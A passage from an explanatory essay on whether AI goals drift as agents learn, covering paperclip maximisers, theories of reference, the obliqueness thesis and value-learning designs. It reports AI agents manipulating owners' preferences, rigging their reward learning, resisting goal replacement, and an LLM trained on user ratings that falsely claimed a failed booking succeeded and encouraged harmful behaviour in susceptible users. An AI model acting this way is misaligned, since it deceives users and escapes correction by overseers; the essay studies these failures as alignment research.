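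All of this concerns models of text and images. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that researchers have hardly tested the hypothesis on models that predict the effects of actions, the kind an agent needs. Similar embeddings might also not refer to the same things. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that, without an independent account of what a representation is about, apparent convergence may be spurious correlation.

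### A good average match

Translating embeddings is a more direct test than comparing them. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents vec2vec, a system that learns to translate between the embeddings of two text models. It trains on a million embeddings from each model, with no texts in common. Training pushes the translations to resemble the target model's own embeddings, to return to the original embeddings when translated back, and to preserve the similarities between texts. Like de Blanc's map between the two corridors, the method relies on structure alone.

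Jha and colleagues tested vec2vec on new texts in batches of 8,192, checking whether the genuine embedding closest to each translation belonged to the right text. Between pairs of five text models, it did 82% to 100% of the time, which is strong evidence that the models share a great deal of structure. Translation to and from CLIP, which was trained partly on images, was less reliable, succeeding 0% to 72% of the time.

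The translators had trained on questions and answers drawn from Wikipedia, and some of them did much worse on hospital records. The translator from a model called GTR to one called E5 found the right text 84% of the time on familiar material but only 1% of the time on the records. Its average cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, fell only from 0.83 to 0.82. A different method also scored 0.83 on familiar texts, though it matched them almost at random. Checking only the average similarity would therefore not have revealed that the translation had failed. Translation between two closely related models still succeeded 100% of the time on the records.

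The errors in Wentworth and Lorell's theorem are averages too. Carol's 0.058 bits come almost entirely from coins that are close to fair. The winning side in the second batch is almost certain for a strongly biased coin, but for a fair coin there is about one bit of uncertainty, and the first batch doesn't help predict the winner. An agent that could affect the bias might make nearly fair coins common, and the average error would then no longer describe the coins it dealt with.

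The agent in the room can manipulate its thermometers in a similar way. In an ordinary room that has had time to settle, either side's readings are enough to work out the air temperature. If the agent wanted to save energy, it could put a small heater beside each thermometer and let the rest of the room go cold. Both sets of readings would still be 21 °C, but the room would no longer have a single temperature.

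## A paperclip maximizer that reconsiders what a paperclip is

Paperclips are harder to define than temperature or diamond, which have physical definitions, because what makes something a paperclip depends partly on what people can do with it. As it learns more about the world, an agent that set out to make as many paperclips as possible might come to doubt that the things it is making are paperclips, and might also wonder why it should make them at all. Totschnig expects any AI with a general understanding of the world to raise both questions, and thinks its goal may well change as a result. If so, designers can take little reassurance from the argument that an agent will protect its goal, because ordinary learning would change the goal without any rewrite that the agent could refuse.

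### Clips that nobody can use

Petersen (2016) points out in *Superintelligence as superethical* that the goal "maximise paperclips" leaves a lot open, including whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips in a computer simulation. His main question is whether clips just like the ones on our desks still count if nobody could ever use them, because the agent has turned all the paper and people into more clips.

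The agent's plans depend on what it counts as a paperclip. Suppose it can make a million clips while leaving the world's paper and people alone, or a trillion by using them up. The second plan scores higher if anything of the right shape counts, but it scores zero if a clip must have some chance of holding paper. Petersen says an agent with this stricter definition would be "considerably less threatening", though it might keep only as much paper and as many office workers as the definition required.

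An agent that settles on the stricter definition may not have changed its goal. If the designers wrote U as a program that checks shape and metal, the program will keep scoring unusable clips as highly as usable ones, whatever the agent concludes about usefulness. If they gave the agent the English word and left it to work out what the word covers, the goal was incomplete from the start, and the agent completed it. The delivery robot was in the same position when it first met a parcel that arrived dry but opened.

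Petersen concedes that his argument may not apply to a precise specification of a paperclip, one that gives the alloy, shape and size within set tolerances. Totschnig thinks he concedes too much. Technical terms depend on other technical terms, as the definition of a metre depends on "light", "vacuum" and "second", and the whole network rests on scientific theories that may turn out to be wrong. If we were asked to pursue a goal phrased in terms of aether, phlogiston or vital force, we could take the words as whoever wrote it understood them and conclude that nobody can achieve the goal, or we could ask what the writer would have meant had they known what we know, which requires guessing at someone else's wishes. Lawyers have long argued over the same choice in interpreting constitutions.

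A defender of fixed goals could say that the goal is still the same in name. Totschnig replies that nobody can predict how a superhuman AI will come to understand our words, so in effect it will decide for itself what its goal is. But the AI doesn't necessarily choose its goal just because we can't predict how it will understand it. Nobody can predict the moves of a strong chess program either, yet it always plays to win. The example of phlogiston does show, however, that a change of theory can leave a goal with no clear meaning. How often this will happen depends on how words get their meaning.

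### Gold that turns out to be blue

On Totschnig's account, a term gets its meaning from other terms and ultimately from a theory. In the 1970s, the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that many terms don't get their meaning this way.

In *Naming and Necessity*, Kripke imagines that gold is really blue and has only looked yellow because of an optical illusion in the places where people mine it. If this were discovered, the newspapers would report that gold had turned out to be blue, not that it doesn't exist. Explorers could similarly have been wrong about how many legs tigers have, and cats could even turn out to be demons. On this view, "gold" refers to a kind of thing that people have come across, and they may be mistaken about any of the features they use to recognise it. Something can also have many of those features without being gold, as fool's gold does.

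Putnam (1973), in *Meaning and Reference*, imagines a planet called Twin Earth, which has a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical formula. In 1750, before anyone knew either formula, a person on Earth and their double on Twin Earth could have had exactly the same thoughts about "water" while referring to different liquids. A liquid counts as water if it is the same liquid as the sample someone points to when they say "water", and it may take a lot of research to find out whether it is. Chemistry therefore changed people's beliefs about water without changing which liquid they meant.

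Designers could write a goal this way, using samples much as they might use labelled pictures of diamonds. They can show the agent some charcoal and some diamonds, tell it that "carbon" means the element these samples share, and let it re-examine the samples whenever its physics changes. The goal still refers to the same element, so the agent can revise its understanding of carbon without changing what it pursues.

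This only works if "the same substance" has a definite meaning, and McDowell argues in *Externalism without Essentialism* that it may not. Putnam later distanced himself from Kripke's essentialism, roughly the view that a substance has an underlying nature that makes it what it is. Without that view, according to McDowell, Putnam has no single notion of sameness general enough to guarantee that scientific terms keep their reference when theories change. This matters little for carbon, because the possible meanings of "the same substance" disagree only about isotopes such as carbon-14. It matters much more for paperclips, which aren't the natural kinds that Kripke and Putnam were mainly discussing. Examining a paperclip under a microscope reveals steel, but that doesn't settle whether something has to be able to hold paper to be a paperclip.

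### A warehouse full of phlogiston

Eighteenth-century chemists believed that burning materials give off a substance called phlogiston. If they had introduced the word to mean "whatever causes combustion", it would refer to oxygen, and phlogiston would exist. In *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms*, Hao describes how philosophers have tried to avoid this result. Putnam suggested giving speakers the benefit of the doubt about what they are referring to if they would accept a reasonable correction to their description of it. The physicist Niels Bohr's early description of the electron was false, but he later corrected it, so he had been referring to electrons all along. In Putnam's view, no reasonable correction would turn the chemists' description of phlogiston into a description of oxygen.

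In the philosopher Stathis Psillos's more explicit version of the test, a term refers to x if x causes the phenomena in question and satisfies D(x), a description of how it causes them. Phlogiston was supposed to leave a fuel as it burned, but oxygen combines with the fuel, so "phlogiston" does not refer to oxygen.

But the test can be too strict if D includes too much. In 1774 the chemist Joseph Priestley focused sunlight on mercuric oxide and collected a gas that he found "five or six times better than common air" for breathing and burning. He called it dephlogisticated air because he believed it contained no phlogiston and could therefore absorb more. His explanation was wrong, yet Hao argues that he was referring to oxygen, because his method still isolates it. On her account, D should include a description of the experiment, since an experiment can keep working after the theory behind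 it has failed. *Structural realism versus standard scientific realism* (2011) goes further and argues that some of the central terms of phlogiston theory can also be regarded as referring to something real.

The choice between these accounts affects what an agent does. Suppose a chemist of Priestley's time builds an agent to fill a warehouse with as much phlogiston as possible. The chemist expects it to collect charcoal, which burns almost completely away and so seemed rich in phlogiston. The agent does this until it learns modern chemistry. If "phlogiston" means whatever causes combustion, the agent should now throw out the charcoal and pump in oxygen, which Priestley called "dephlogisticated air". If the word refers to nothing, every warehouse scores zero, and the agent has no reason to do anything. If the agent goes by what the chemist would have wanted, it probably keeps the charcoal.

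Totschnig is right in this case, because the agent has learned something true about the world and its goal can't simply carry on as before. But "carbon" kept most of its meaning through the same revolution in chemistry. The argument about meaning therefore shows that drift is possible for any goal stated in a theory's terms, and likely for a goal about something that doesn't exist, but not that drift is necessary. It's hard to say how often that will happen. Hao quotes an argument Putnam considered, that none of the theoretical terms of older science referred to anything, so we should expect the same of ours. She thinks "electron" and "oxygen" are counterexamples. Designers who share her view have good reason to tie their terms to samples or repeatable experiments.

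### A goal with no justification

Totschnig puts more weight on his argument about validity, which he considers incontrovertible. He argues that a general AI would understand what goals are and what its own goal means. It would know that a goal gets its authority from the value or principle it serves, and that a goal without such a basis is "irrelevant and moot". A self-driving car never changes its goal because it can learn only about road traffic, but a general AI could learn where values come from and would then keep only a goal it found valid.

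Philosophers disagree about whether values come from the objective world, reason, evolution or the agent's own will. Totschnig argues that, whichever view is right, we should expect the AI to replace its original goal once it finds values in that source. He concludes that we needn't fear a paperclip maximiser but also can't hope to build a superhuman AI that stays under our control.

A paperclip maximizer might well come to believe that nothing justifies making paperclips. Suppose it is 99% sure of this. It can keep its goal and make 100 clips, or adopt a better-founded goal and make none. The expected utility is 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 100 = 100 for keeping the goal and 0 for switching. Its 99% confidence doesn't affect the result, because its utility function gives a clip the same value whether or not anything justifies making it.

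Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* makes the same point without numbers. A paperclip maximizer chooses actions by predicting how many clips each will lead to, which is a purely factual matter, and never considers which goals are justified. It could predict everything a moral philosopher would say about paperclips and still not act on any of it. This contradicts what Arbital calls "universalist moral internalism", the theory that anyone who knows what is right is motivated to do it. An agent that can outwit us at everything practical would be just as dangerous even if a supporter of that theory denied that it was really intelligent or really understood morality.

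Petersen describes a difficulty with the idea that an agent could act on a norm it doesn't already have. He calls it Hume's dilemma, after the philosopher David Hume. If an agent has a reason to revise its final goal, it must be judging the goal by some further standard, and that standard was already its real final goal. Otherwise, the change is arbitrary. Totschnig's AI has a further standard, since it wants its goals to be valid. It would give up paperclips for the same reason that the delivery robot gave up the outdoor route.

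Petersen thinks an agent can judge its goals by how well they fit with each other and with its beliefs, and that this kind of coherence is too formal to count as a goal itself. An agent whose instructions both demand and forbid very small clips would have to resolve the conflict. In his view, it would also see itself as continuing its designers' project, work out why they wanted clips, and decide to make useful ones. If it extended the same reasoning to everyone else's goals, it might become ethical. Petersen gives about a 30% chance that superintelligences will automatically turn out this way. His argument is about agents with vague or conflicting goals, and he admits that one with a simple, precise goal could still be a serious danger. He also cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who objected to a related argument on the grounds that someone could be perfectly coherent and still want to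 maximise suffering.

*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that an agent can abandon a goal without breaking any rule of instrumental rationality. This removes an objection to Totschnig's view, but it doesn't identify anything that would cause an agent to abandon its goal.

The 99% calculation assumes an agent that computes expected utility from a fixed table. A system that has learned from human writing could have picked up our habit of asking whether our aims are justified, and of sometimes acting on the answer. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad propose testing for this with evolutionary debunking arguments, which try to undermine our moral beliefs by pointing to their evolutionary origins. They note that these arguments support drastic revisions to human values, and that a system that becomes misaligned in response to one is probably vulnerable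 in other ways. An agent that already wants its goals to be justified is therefore likely to change its goal if it starts with one as arbitrary as making paperclips. For other agents, the argument about validity shows at most that drift is possible.

### The obliqueness thesis

In the agents discussed so far, we could tell which part held the goal and which held the beliefs. Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that advanced agents will divide so neatly. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an April 2026 LessWrong essay, endorses her "obliqueness thesis" and goes further.

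Taylor argues against a strong version of the orthogonality thesis. The weak version is only about which agents are possible, so it could be true however much an agent's goals drift. The strong version, as Arbital defines it, adds that an intelligent agent needs no special complications to pursue an arbitrary goal. If aliens offered us a million dollars for every paperclip, we could work out how to make a lot of them without unusual difficulty, and an agent that simply wanted paperclips should find it no harder. Arbital accepts that the strong version would be false if an agent had special difficulty ensuring that it kept pursuing its goal.

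Taylor also rejects the opposite extreme, the view that all goals converge as intelligence increases, which she calls diagonality. She thinks greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values without leading every agent to the same ones.

Taylor argues that intelligence and goals will be correlated, because more intelligent agents tend to adopt more accurate ontologies and a utility function is easiest to state in a particular ontology. Paperclips, for instance, seem a more natural thing to care about at roughly human intelligence than above it. Some translations between ontologies will also distort the goal. Taylor compares translation to lining up two floor plans of a house when the second has more rooms and connects them differently. She doubts that anyone will find a satisfactory method, but says she would drop the argument if someone did. A commenter replies that the failed attempts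 so far are very weak evidence that the problem has no solution.

An agent can also change its plans by thinking, without any new observations. Suppose an agent's U counts paperclips if some distant digit of π is even and staples if it is odd. The agent can make 100 clips or 80 staples. Before it calculates the digit, it considers odd and even equally likely, so making clips has an expected utility of 50 and making staples 40. If it then calculates that the digit is odd, the staples are worth 80 and the clips nothing. The agent switches to staples because its belief about mathematics has changed, and U is still the same formula.

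Taylor thinks not every case will be so tidy. Her model is logical induction, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. It works like a betting market in which programs bet on the statements and a theorem prover gradually settles the bets. Some statements can never be settled, and the algorithm could give them almost any probability in the long run, so two reasoners of this kind may never agree about them. But it is hard to tell in advance which statements these are, and their probabilities all keep shifting as the algorithm makes them more consistent. If a designer added a symbol for utility, the algorithm's judgments about utility would shift in the same way, so no part of the system would hold a fixed set of values.

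One commenter objects that the strong version already allows for this, because it excludes any difficulty inherent in the goal. If a goal depends on a statement that nobody can settle, the goal itself is hard to pursue, and an agent paid to pursue it would have the same trouble. The objection seems right for the agent with the digit of π, whose formula determines what it should do once it knows the answer. But if utility is only a symbol that gets all its content from the algorithm's changing judgments, the agent has no formula to stay faithful to.

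Taylor also argues from symmetry. People who think hard about ethics often notice that two things they had treated differently are alike in every way that seems relevant, and adjust their values to match. Someone who would rescue a drowning child nearby may decide that distance makes no difference and start giving money to strangers abroad. Taylor finds it hard to see this as a change of belief with the values held constant. But the person may have wanted to treat like cases alike from the beginning. A paperclip maximiser whose U counts only clips that bend clockwise could notice that the mirror-image clips hold paper just as well and still make none of them.

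Her argument about consistency is stronger, although it applies to fewer agents. Consider an agent that prefers clips to staples, staples to pins, and pins to clips, and will pay a cent each time to exchange what it has for something it prefers. After three trades it can be back where it started, three cents poorer, and it can repeat this indefinitely. A more intelligent version would probably notice, and to stop losing money it would have to give up at least one of its three preferences, though the preferences themselves don't determine which. Taylor expects less intelligent agents to have inconsistent values like these, because full consistency takes too much computation in a complicated world. For them, becoming more rational involves some change of values, but an agent that began with a consistent U would have no such inconsistency to fix.

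*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) reaches a similar view from biology. Evolution shaped perception, learning and reasoning to serve an organism's needs, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is good evidence that values guide learning but weaker evidence that learning changes values, and an argument for drift needs the second claim.

Taylor's arguments suggest that drift is likely but not inevitable in agents that learned their values and beliefs with the same machinery, as humans did. She doesn't claim to know how large the effect is. Her rough guess is that intelligence and values are three degrees apart, almost diagonal, though she admits it is unclear what question this answers. One commenter would put the angle at about 60 degrees.

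### Physics students and lost faith

Learning quantum mechanics is about as large an ontology change as a person can go through. On one common interpretation, the theory replaces the single history of classical physics with an enormous branching tree of histories. Yet a commenter on the April 2026 essay points out that physics students don't usually change their taste in art or stop having sex after an introductory course. Another replies that it depends on the change. People who start or stop believing in an all-powerful, perfectly good God often change their goals, and people who change their minds about what a person is might too.

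The two examples are consistent if we consider what the goals are about. Quantum mechanics makes almost the same predictions as classical physics about paintings and romantic partners, so the students' goals still apply to the same things. A believer who wants to serve God and then concludes that there is no God is like the agent that was collecting phlogiston. The believer may also lose the justification for other goals, such as keeping the Sabbath. People care whether their goals are justified, so Totschnig's argument about validity works for them.

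The second commenter adds that a more intelligent agent will go through more ontology changes, so at least one is more likely to affect its goal. If each change had a 2% chance of doing so, an agent would have a 64% chance of losing its original goal within 50 changes. But this assumes that the risk stays the same. If the agent got better at translating its goal and halved the risk with each change, the total risk would stay below 4% however many changes it went through.

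The essayist objected that a college course doesn't make students orders of magnitude smarter. The first commenter replied that, in that case, the increase in intelligence would be what changes the goals, not the new ontology. The students are therefore a good counterexample to the claim that a new ontology always brings new goals, but they aren't evidence of what a huge increase in intelligence would do.

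Another LessWrong post argues that more intelligent AIs will store what they know in more compressed forms. It argues that their goals will be compressed too, and may become very simple, like filling the universe with copies of one tiny shape. A commenter replies that a change of ontology affects how an agent describes its goal but not the core of the goal, which "simply gets reinterpreted, as faithfully as possible". The new description may be longer than the old one. Another commenter adds that dogs seem to have more complex goals than single-celled organisms, and people more complex goals than dogs.

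The post's author answers that an agent has to represent its goal somehow, and that pressure to simplify may not distinguish much between goals and beliefs. In people, wanting something often looks like a deep-rooted belief that it would be good. The reply is fair because "as faithfully as possible" assumes that some part of the agent is trying to be faithful. De Blanc's map and Hibbard's matching program were attempts to build such a part. The commenter has refuted the claim that drift is necessary by showing that a goal can survive a change of ontology, but hasn't shown that a goal will survive in a system where nobody has built anything to preserve it.

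### Rivals that don't care about paperclips

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible and that a superintelligence might be indifferent to human beings, but argues that paperclip maximisers are unlikely to outcompete other agents. To keep its goal, a paperclip maximiser has to preserve the concept of a paperclip through every change of ontology, and keep treating paperclips as its final goal even after discovering that it wants them only because of an accident of training. It also has to reject improvements that would change its motives. All of this takes computing power. Rivals that value intelligence and power for their own sake don't have to keep translating between basic physics and paperclips, so they should gradually outcompete it.

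The usual reply is that a paperclip maximiser can pursue science and power as means to more clips. Arbital argues that it wouldn't be at a disadvantage against a more curious rival, because an agent at least as clever as we are can see as well as we can that curiosity is useful, and will investigate whatever a curious agent would. The essay responds that this shows only that the agent can behave like its rivals, not that its goal will survive a long contest with them.

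The outcome depends on whether translation takes a fixed share of the agent's resources or a fixed amount. Suppose two agents each double their resources in every round of competition, except that the paperclip maximiser loses 1% of its resources per round to translation. After 100 rounds it will be about 37% of its rival's size, and after 1,000 rounds less than 0.01%. But translation might instead take a fixed amount, such as the memory needed to store a definition of a paperclip. If this takes up 1% of the agent's resources in the first round, it takes up 0.5% in the second and 0.25% in the third, and the agent never falls more than about 2% behind. The second assumption seems more realistic, since an agent that is still expanding has little need to count paperclips.

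The rivals may have to translate their values too. "Intelligence" and "power" are also concepts, and an agent that values them for their own sake will have to decide what they mean each time its ontology changes. More intelligence doesn't always win, either. One commenter gives the example of ants, which are very successful because they fit their surroundings so well, and suggests that swarms of simple, fast-changing programs might outcompete very clever ones. The essay's author replies that ants aren't competing with us for control of the future, and that we could change their environment faster than they could adapt.

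Even if the essay is right about who wins, this kind of competition changes which agents exist without changing what any of them wants. A paperclip maximiser that loses to a rival never stops wanting paperclips. Selection could cause value drift within a single agent only if it acted on the agent's parts or on successive versions of the agent. The essay suggests that something similar has happened to people, whose evolved urge to explore the next valley has grown into a desire to map the early universe. But people didn't begin with a fixed formula, so this is better evidence about trained systems than about an agent with an explicit U.

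The argument therefore makes it likely that goals like paperclips will become rare, if competition lasts a long time and the disadvantage of keeping such a goal grows with the agent. For any one agent, it shows only that drift is possible. The essay lists several findings that would count against it, such as capable models that keep their literal training targets through major ontology changes, or agents with narrow goals that regularly beat agents optimising for intelligence.

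The author regards early victory as the strongest objection. A paperclip maximiser might defeat all its rivals before its goal put it at a disadvantage, leaving nothing to select against it. The author replies that staying in control would still take enormous intelligence, because the agent would have to repair itself, police its descendants and prepare for threats it couldn't foresee. It would therefore have a reason to keep putting off making paperclips. If it never felt safe enough to start, it could keep its original goal but spend its whole existence acquiring power, as its rivals would have done, without making any paperclips.

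## An agent that is still learning what its goal is

A paperclip maximiser starts with a goal, even if it later has to work out what counts as a paperclip. Designers who can't write down what they want could instead build an agent that learns its goal from people as it works. Such an agent will seem to want different things as it gathers evidence, as its designers intend. A higher-level goal can stay fixed, but this doesn't guarantee that the agent will find out what people want, because it may be able to change what they want.

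### Averaging over possible goals

Suppose an agent shops for an owner who wants either apples or bananas. It doesn't know which, so it gives each a probability of 50%. In the time available, it can get ten apples or four bananas. One candidate utility function counts apples and the other counts bananas.

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, describes how an agent can act sensibly in this position. It scores an action a by

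value(a) = Σₕ P(h | a) × Σᵤ P(u | h) × u(h)

Here h is a complete history of everything the agent will have done and observed by the end of its task. P(h | a) is the probability of that history if the agent takes action a, given what it has observed so far. Each u is a candidate utility function, and P(u | h) is the probability that u is the right one, given the history. Designers must supply the rule for P(u | h). In *value loading*, Dewey gives the simple example of an AI that completely trusts what its programmers say.

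If the agent doesn't ask, its best option is to get apples, which scores 0.5 × 10 = 5. If it asks first, it will get what the owner wants, which is ten apples half the time and four bananas the other half. Asking therefore scores 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7, so the agent asks even though nobody told it to seek information.

This works because the formula uses the probabilities the agent will have at the end. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, shows what happens if designers use its present probabilities instead. Ten apples would then score 5 and four bananas 2, whatever the owner said. Asking would score 3.5 on average and not asking 5, so the agent wouldn't ask. (Armstrong's own agent is unsure whether it should bake a cake or kill people. It can make one cake or cause three deaths, and it decides not to ask.)

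The inner sum in Dewey's formula takes a history and returns a number:

U(h) = Σᵤ P(u | h) × u(h)

This is an ordinary utility function over histories, and it never changes. A history in which the owner says "bananas" and the agent brings four of them has a utility of 4, before and after the owner speaks. The LessWrong post *value learners and wireheading*, about Dewey's paper, points out that a rule for changing utility functions in response to a history amounts to a utility function. "The owner wants bananas" is a belief, and getting bananas is a subgoal. The agent welcomes evidence about the candidate utility functions, but by the goal-preservation argument it would resist an attempt to replace the rule for P(u | h).

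### Learning from a person who can teach

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) makes the person an active partner. In its model, now often called an assistance game, a human and a robot receive the same reward, but only the human knows the reward function. The robot "always has the fixed objective of optimizing reward for the human". If it sees that someone wants coffee in the morning, it learns to make coffee for that person without wanting any itself.

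The human has a reason to teach the robot their preferences. In one of the paper's examples, the human makes two office supplies while the robot watches, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to the human and a staple 0.48. Someone working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. But a robot that inferred a clear preference from this would make 90 more paperclips, worth 46.8. If the human instead makes one of each, worth 1, the robot can infer that the two are about equally valuable and make 50 of each, worth 50.

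Early work on assistance games used small grids and at most about ten possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (2025) scales the approach to an environment with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

### Asking the owner and steering the owner

If the shopping agent asks a neutral question, it has a 50% chance of becoming certain of apples and a 50% chance of becoming certain of bananas. The expected probability of apples after the answer is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 50%, the same as before. Ordinary Bayesian beliefs also work this way, since someone who expects an answer to make them more confident should already be more confident. Armstrong calls the corresponding condition for goals "conservation of expected ethics".

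Now suppose the agent can describe the apples so temptingly that most owners who wanted bananas change their minds, and 90% end up asking for apples. If the learning rule accepts whatever the owner finally says, the expected probability of apples is 90%. Describing the apples this way scores 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4, compared with 7 for asking a neutral question, so the agent steers the owner toward apples.

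Judged by the owner's original wishes, steering scores only 0.5 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 5.4, because 40% of the time the agent brings apples to someone who had wanted bananas. The agent has changed its target instead of discovering it. It hasn't changed U(h), which still gives every history the same number.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines two conditions that separate learning a goal from changing it. Its "reward function" is what Dewey calls a utility function. A learning process is riggable if the agent's actions can change the expected reward function, which is the average of the candidate reward functions weighted by their final probabilities. A neutral question leaves that average at half apples and half bananas, but steering moves it to nine tenths apples, so a process that allows steering is riggable.

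The stricter condition is that the process be uninfluenceable. This means that the right reward function depends only on the environment, and the agent's history is only evidence about which environment it is in:

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

Here R is a reward function and μ is a possible environment, such as one in which the owner woke up wanting bananas. The agent can affect how much it learns about what the owner wanted this morning, but it can't change what the owner wanted. But it can often affect what the owner will say at noon.

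Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process may still be influenceable. In an example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is normally rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, it can arrange to be rewarded if the other side wins instead. Either way, it has a 50% chance of being rewarded for a white win, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will do this, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

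The shopping agent could use the same trick if apples and bananas were equally likely to be in season. It could persuade the owner in advance to want whichever fruit turned out to be plentiful. The expected probability that the owner wants apples would stay at 50%, but the agent would always have the easier job. Armstrong's 2015 paper deals with such cases by requiring that the expected probability stay the same given any fact, including which fruit is plentiful.

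Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. If the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected reward function after every history. But the two processes lead to the same optimal behaviour, so replacing the first with the second wouldn't stop the chess agent from playing to lose.

### What the owner would have said

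A riggable agent may also avoid learning, or put effort into being told what it already knows. Armstrong and colleagues trained simple agents in a grid with a pile of money, a stethoscope, a mother and a father. The agent learned whether it should be a banker or a doctor by asking a parent. A banker got a reward of 10 for the money, a doctor got a reward of 1 for the stethoscope, and each step reduced the total by 0.1.

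When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the agent avoided them and took the money. Until it asked, it counted itself as half a banker, so it scored 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. By the parents' standard, it earned −0.1. When the mother was certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the agent walked to the mother before collecting the money. This earned it 9.5, whereas a banker going straight to the money would have earned 9.9.

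The paper's remedy is to base the goal on what would have happened without the agent's interference. An agent told to maximise the reward function that someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago can't influence its goal. If the instruction refers to whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write the note itself. But if it refers to what someone would have written had nobody turned the agent on, the process is uninfluenceable again, because a forged note is no evidence of what that person would have written. Similarly, the shopping agent could aim to get whatever its owner would have requested if they hadn't heard about the tempting apples.

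The remedy may also exclude good reasons for the owner to change their mind. If the agent reports that the bananas are mouldy, the owner will probably ask for apples, but an agent that followed the original request would still bring the bananas. To do better, it would have to work out why the owner wanted bananas, and whether the news changed the owner's goal or only a belief about how to achieve it.

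### Owners whose preferences change

An uninfluenceable process needs some fact about the owner's preferences that the agent can't affect. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game, that fact is the human's reward parameter, which is static by definition. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets the human's preferences differ from round to round, but the whole sequence is fixed before the game begins, so the assistant can't influence it.

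*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In one of its examples, Bob doesn't want a recommender system to show him conspiracy theories, but if it does, he becomes a conspiracy theorist who wants more. The first recommendation scores −100 by his original preferences, and each later one scores 100 by his new ones. A system that adds up his satisfaction at each step does better by converting him if it makes at least three recommendations.

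The system could instead judge everything by Bob's initial preferences. This protects him if he starts out uninterested in conspiracy theories. But if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the system will try to keep him one, even if he later changes his mind.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious. One of the cautious objectives requires the system's behaviour to score at least as well as doing nothing under every reward function the person might come to have. In Bob's case, only doing nothing meets this requirement. They also note that the influence can seem desirable when the same numbers are used to describe a different story, so the mathematics alone may not be enough to tell whether a system has educated someone or manipulated them.

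Systems can learn to steer people without anyone intending it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on ratings from simulated users. In one task, the model tried to book travel with a tool that failed. It learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip, for instance by asking if they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In another task, only 2% of users gave good ratings for encouraging harmful behaviour. The model learned to identify those users and encourage their harmful behaviour, while treating the others appropriately.

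Studies of real people show that AI can influence preferences, but they do not always show what kind of change has taken place. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a 28-day trial with OpenAI in which 981 people were asked to chat with ChatGPT every day. The conversations shifted people's preferences towards AI and away from humans, but only when the subject was personal.

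This may have happened because people learned that an AI could give them something they already wanted, rather than because their ultimate goals changed. In the same paper's shorter experiments, people who talked to an AI for five minutes found it more supportive and less judgmental than they had expected.

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, measured values more directly by asking 200 adults to write advice for people facing real dilemmas. Some first discussed a dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions not to recommend a decision, while others read a fixed AI-written text. Those who had a conversation then gave personal interests more weight relative to social ones than the readers did, by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, but the difference had almost disappeared by the next task. An agent that asks people about their values right after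 talking with them may therefore be measuring its own influence.

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) argues that people form many of their preferences through interaction. If so, there may be no earlier preference for the agent to discover. Kanwal and Tran propose limits on how an AI may change people, including that people should still endorse the course of events when they look back on it. An agent could meet this limit by thoroughly persuading its owner, so it isn't enough by itself. They combine it with other limits, including some on manipulation.

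Designers also have to decide which changes to follow. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) discusses people whose moral judgments depended on fewer considerations in later sessions. If they had worked out what mattered to them, an AI should follow their later judgments, but if they had stopped considering all the information, perhaps it should not. But *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that a system tied to people's past preferences will become more misaligned as the world changes.

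### When the learning rule is wrong

A learning rule can be uninfluenceable and still be wrong. Suppose the shopping agent studies old receipts and treats each purchase of apples as twice as likely if the owner prefers apples. Ten such receipts raise its confidence in apples from 50% to 99.9%. If the local shop never sold bananas, the receipts are no evidence of a preference, and more of them will make the agent more confident in its mistake. If the owner wants pears and no candidate utility function counts pears, the agent can never find out, because it gave that possibility a probability of zero at the start.

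In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares warns that a machine acts as programmed, and that a formal specification may not match what people intended. Having the agent learn its goal doesn't remove this problem, because designers still have to specify how it learns.

The designers could try to correct the rule later, but Armstrong and colleagues think that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. An uninfluenceable process avoids this, but its designers have to get much more right in advance. *value learners and wireheading* proposes testing designs that learn from people by asking whether the agent would expect to gain from pressing a magic button that rewrote those people's brains. The shopping agent that accepts whatever its owner finally says would press the button.

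The same post describes a problem with approximations. No real agent can consider every complete history, so designers might have their agent plan only three years ahead. After two years, it would be planning for the fifth year, which its original plan ignored. The agent therefore has a reason at the start to make its later selves keep the original deadline. Its designers meant the three-year limit only as a shortcut, but the agent would treat it as part of its goal.

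### Who the owner is

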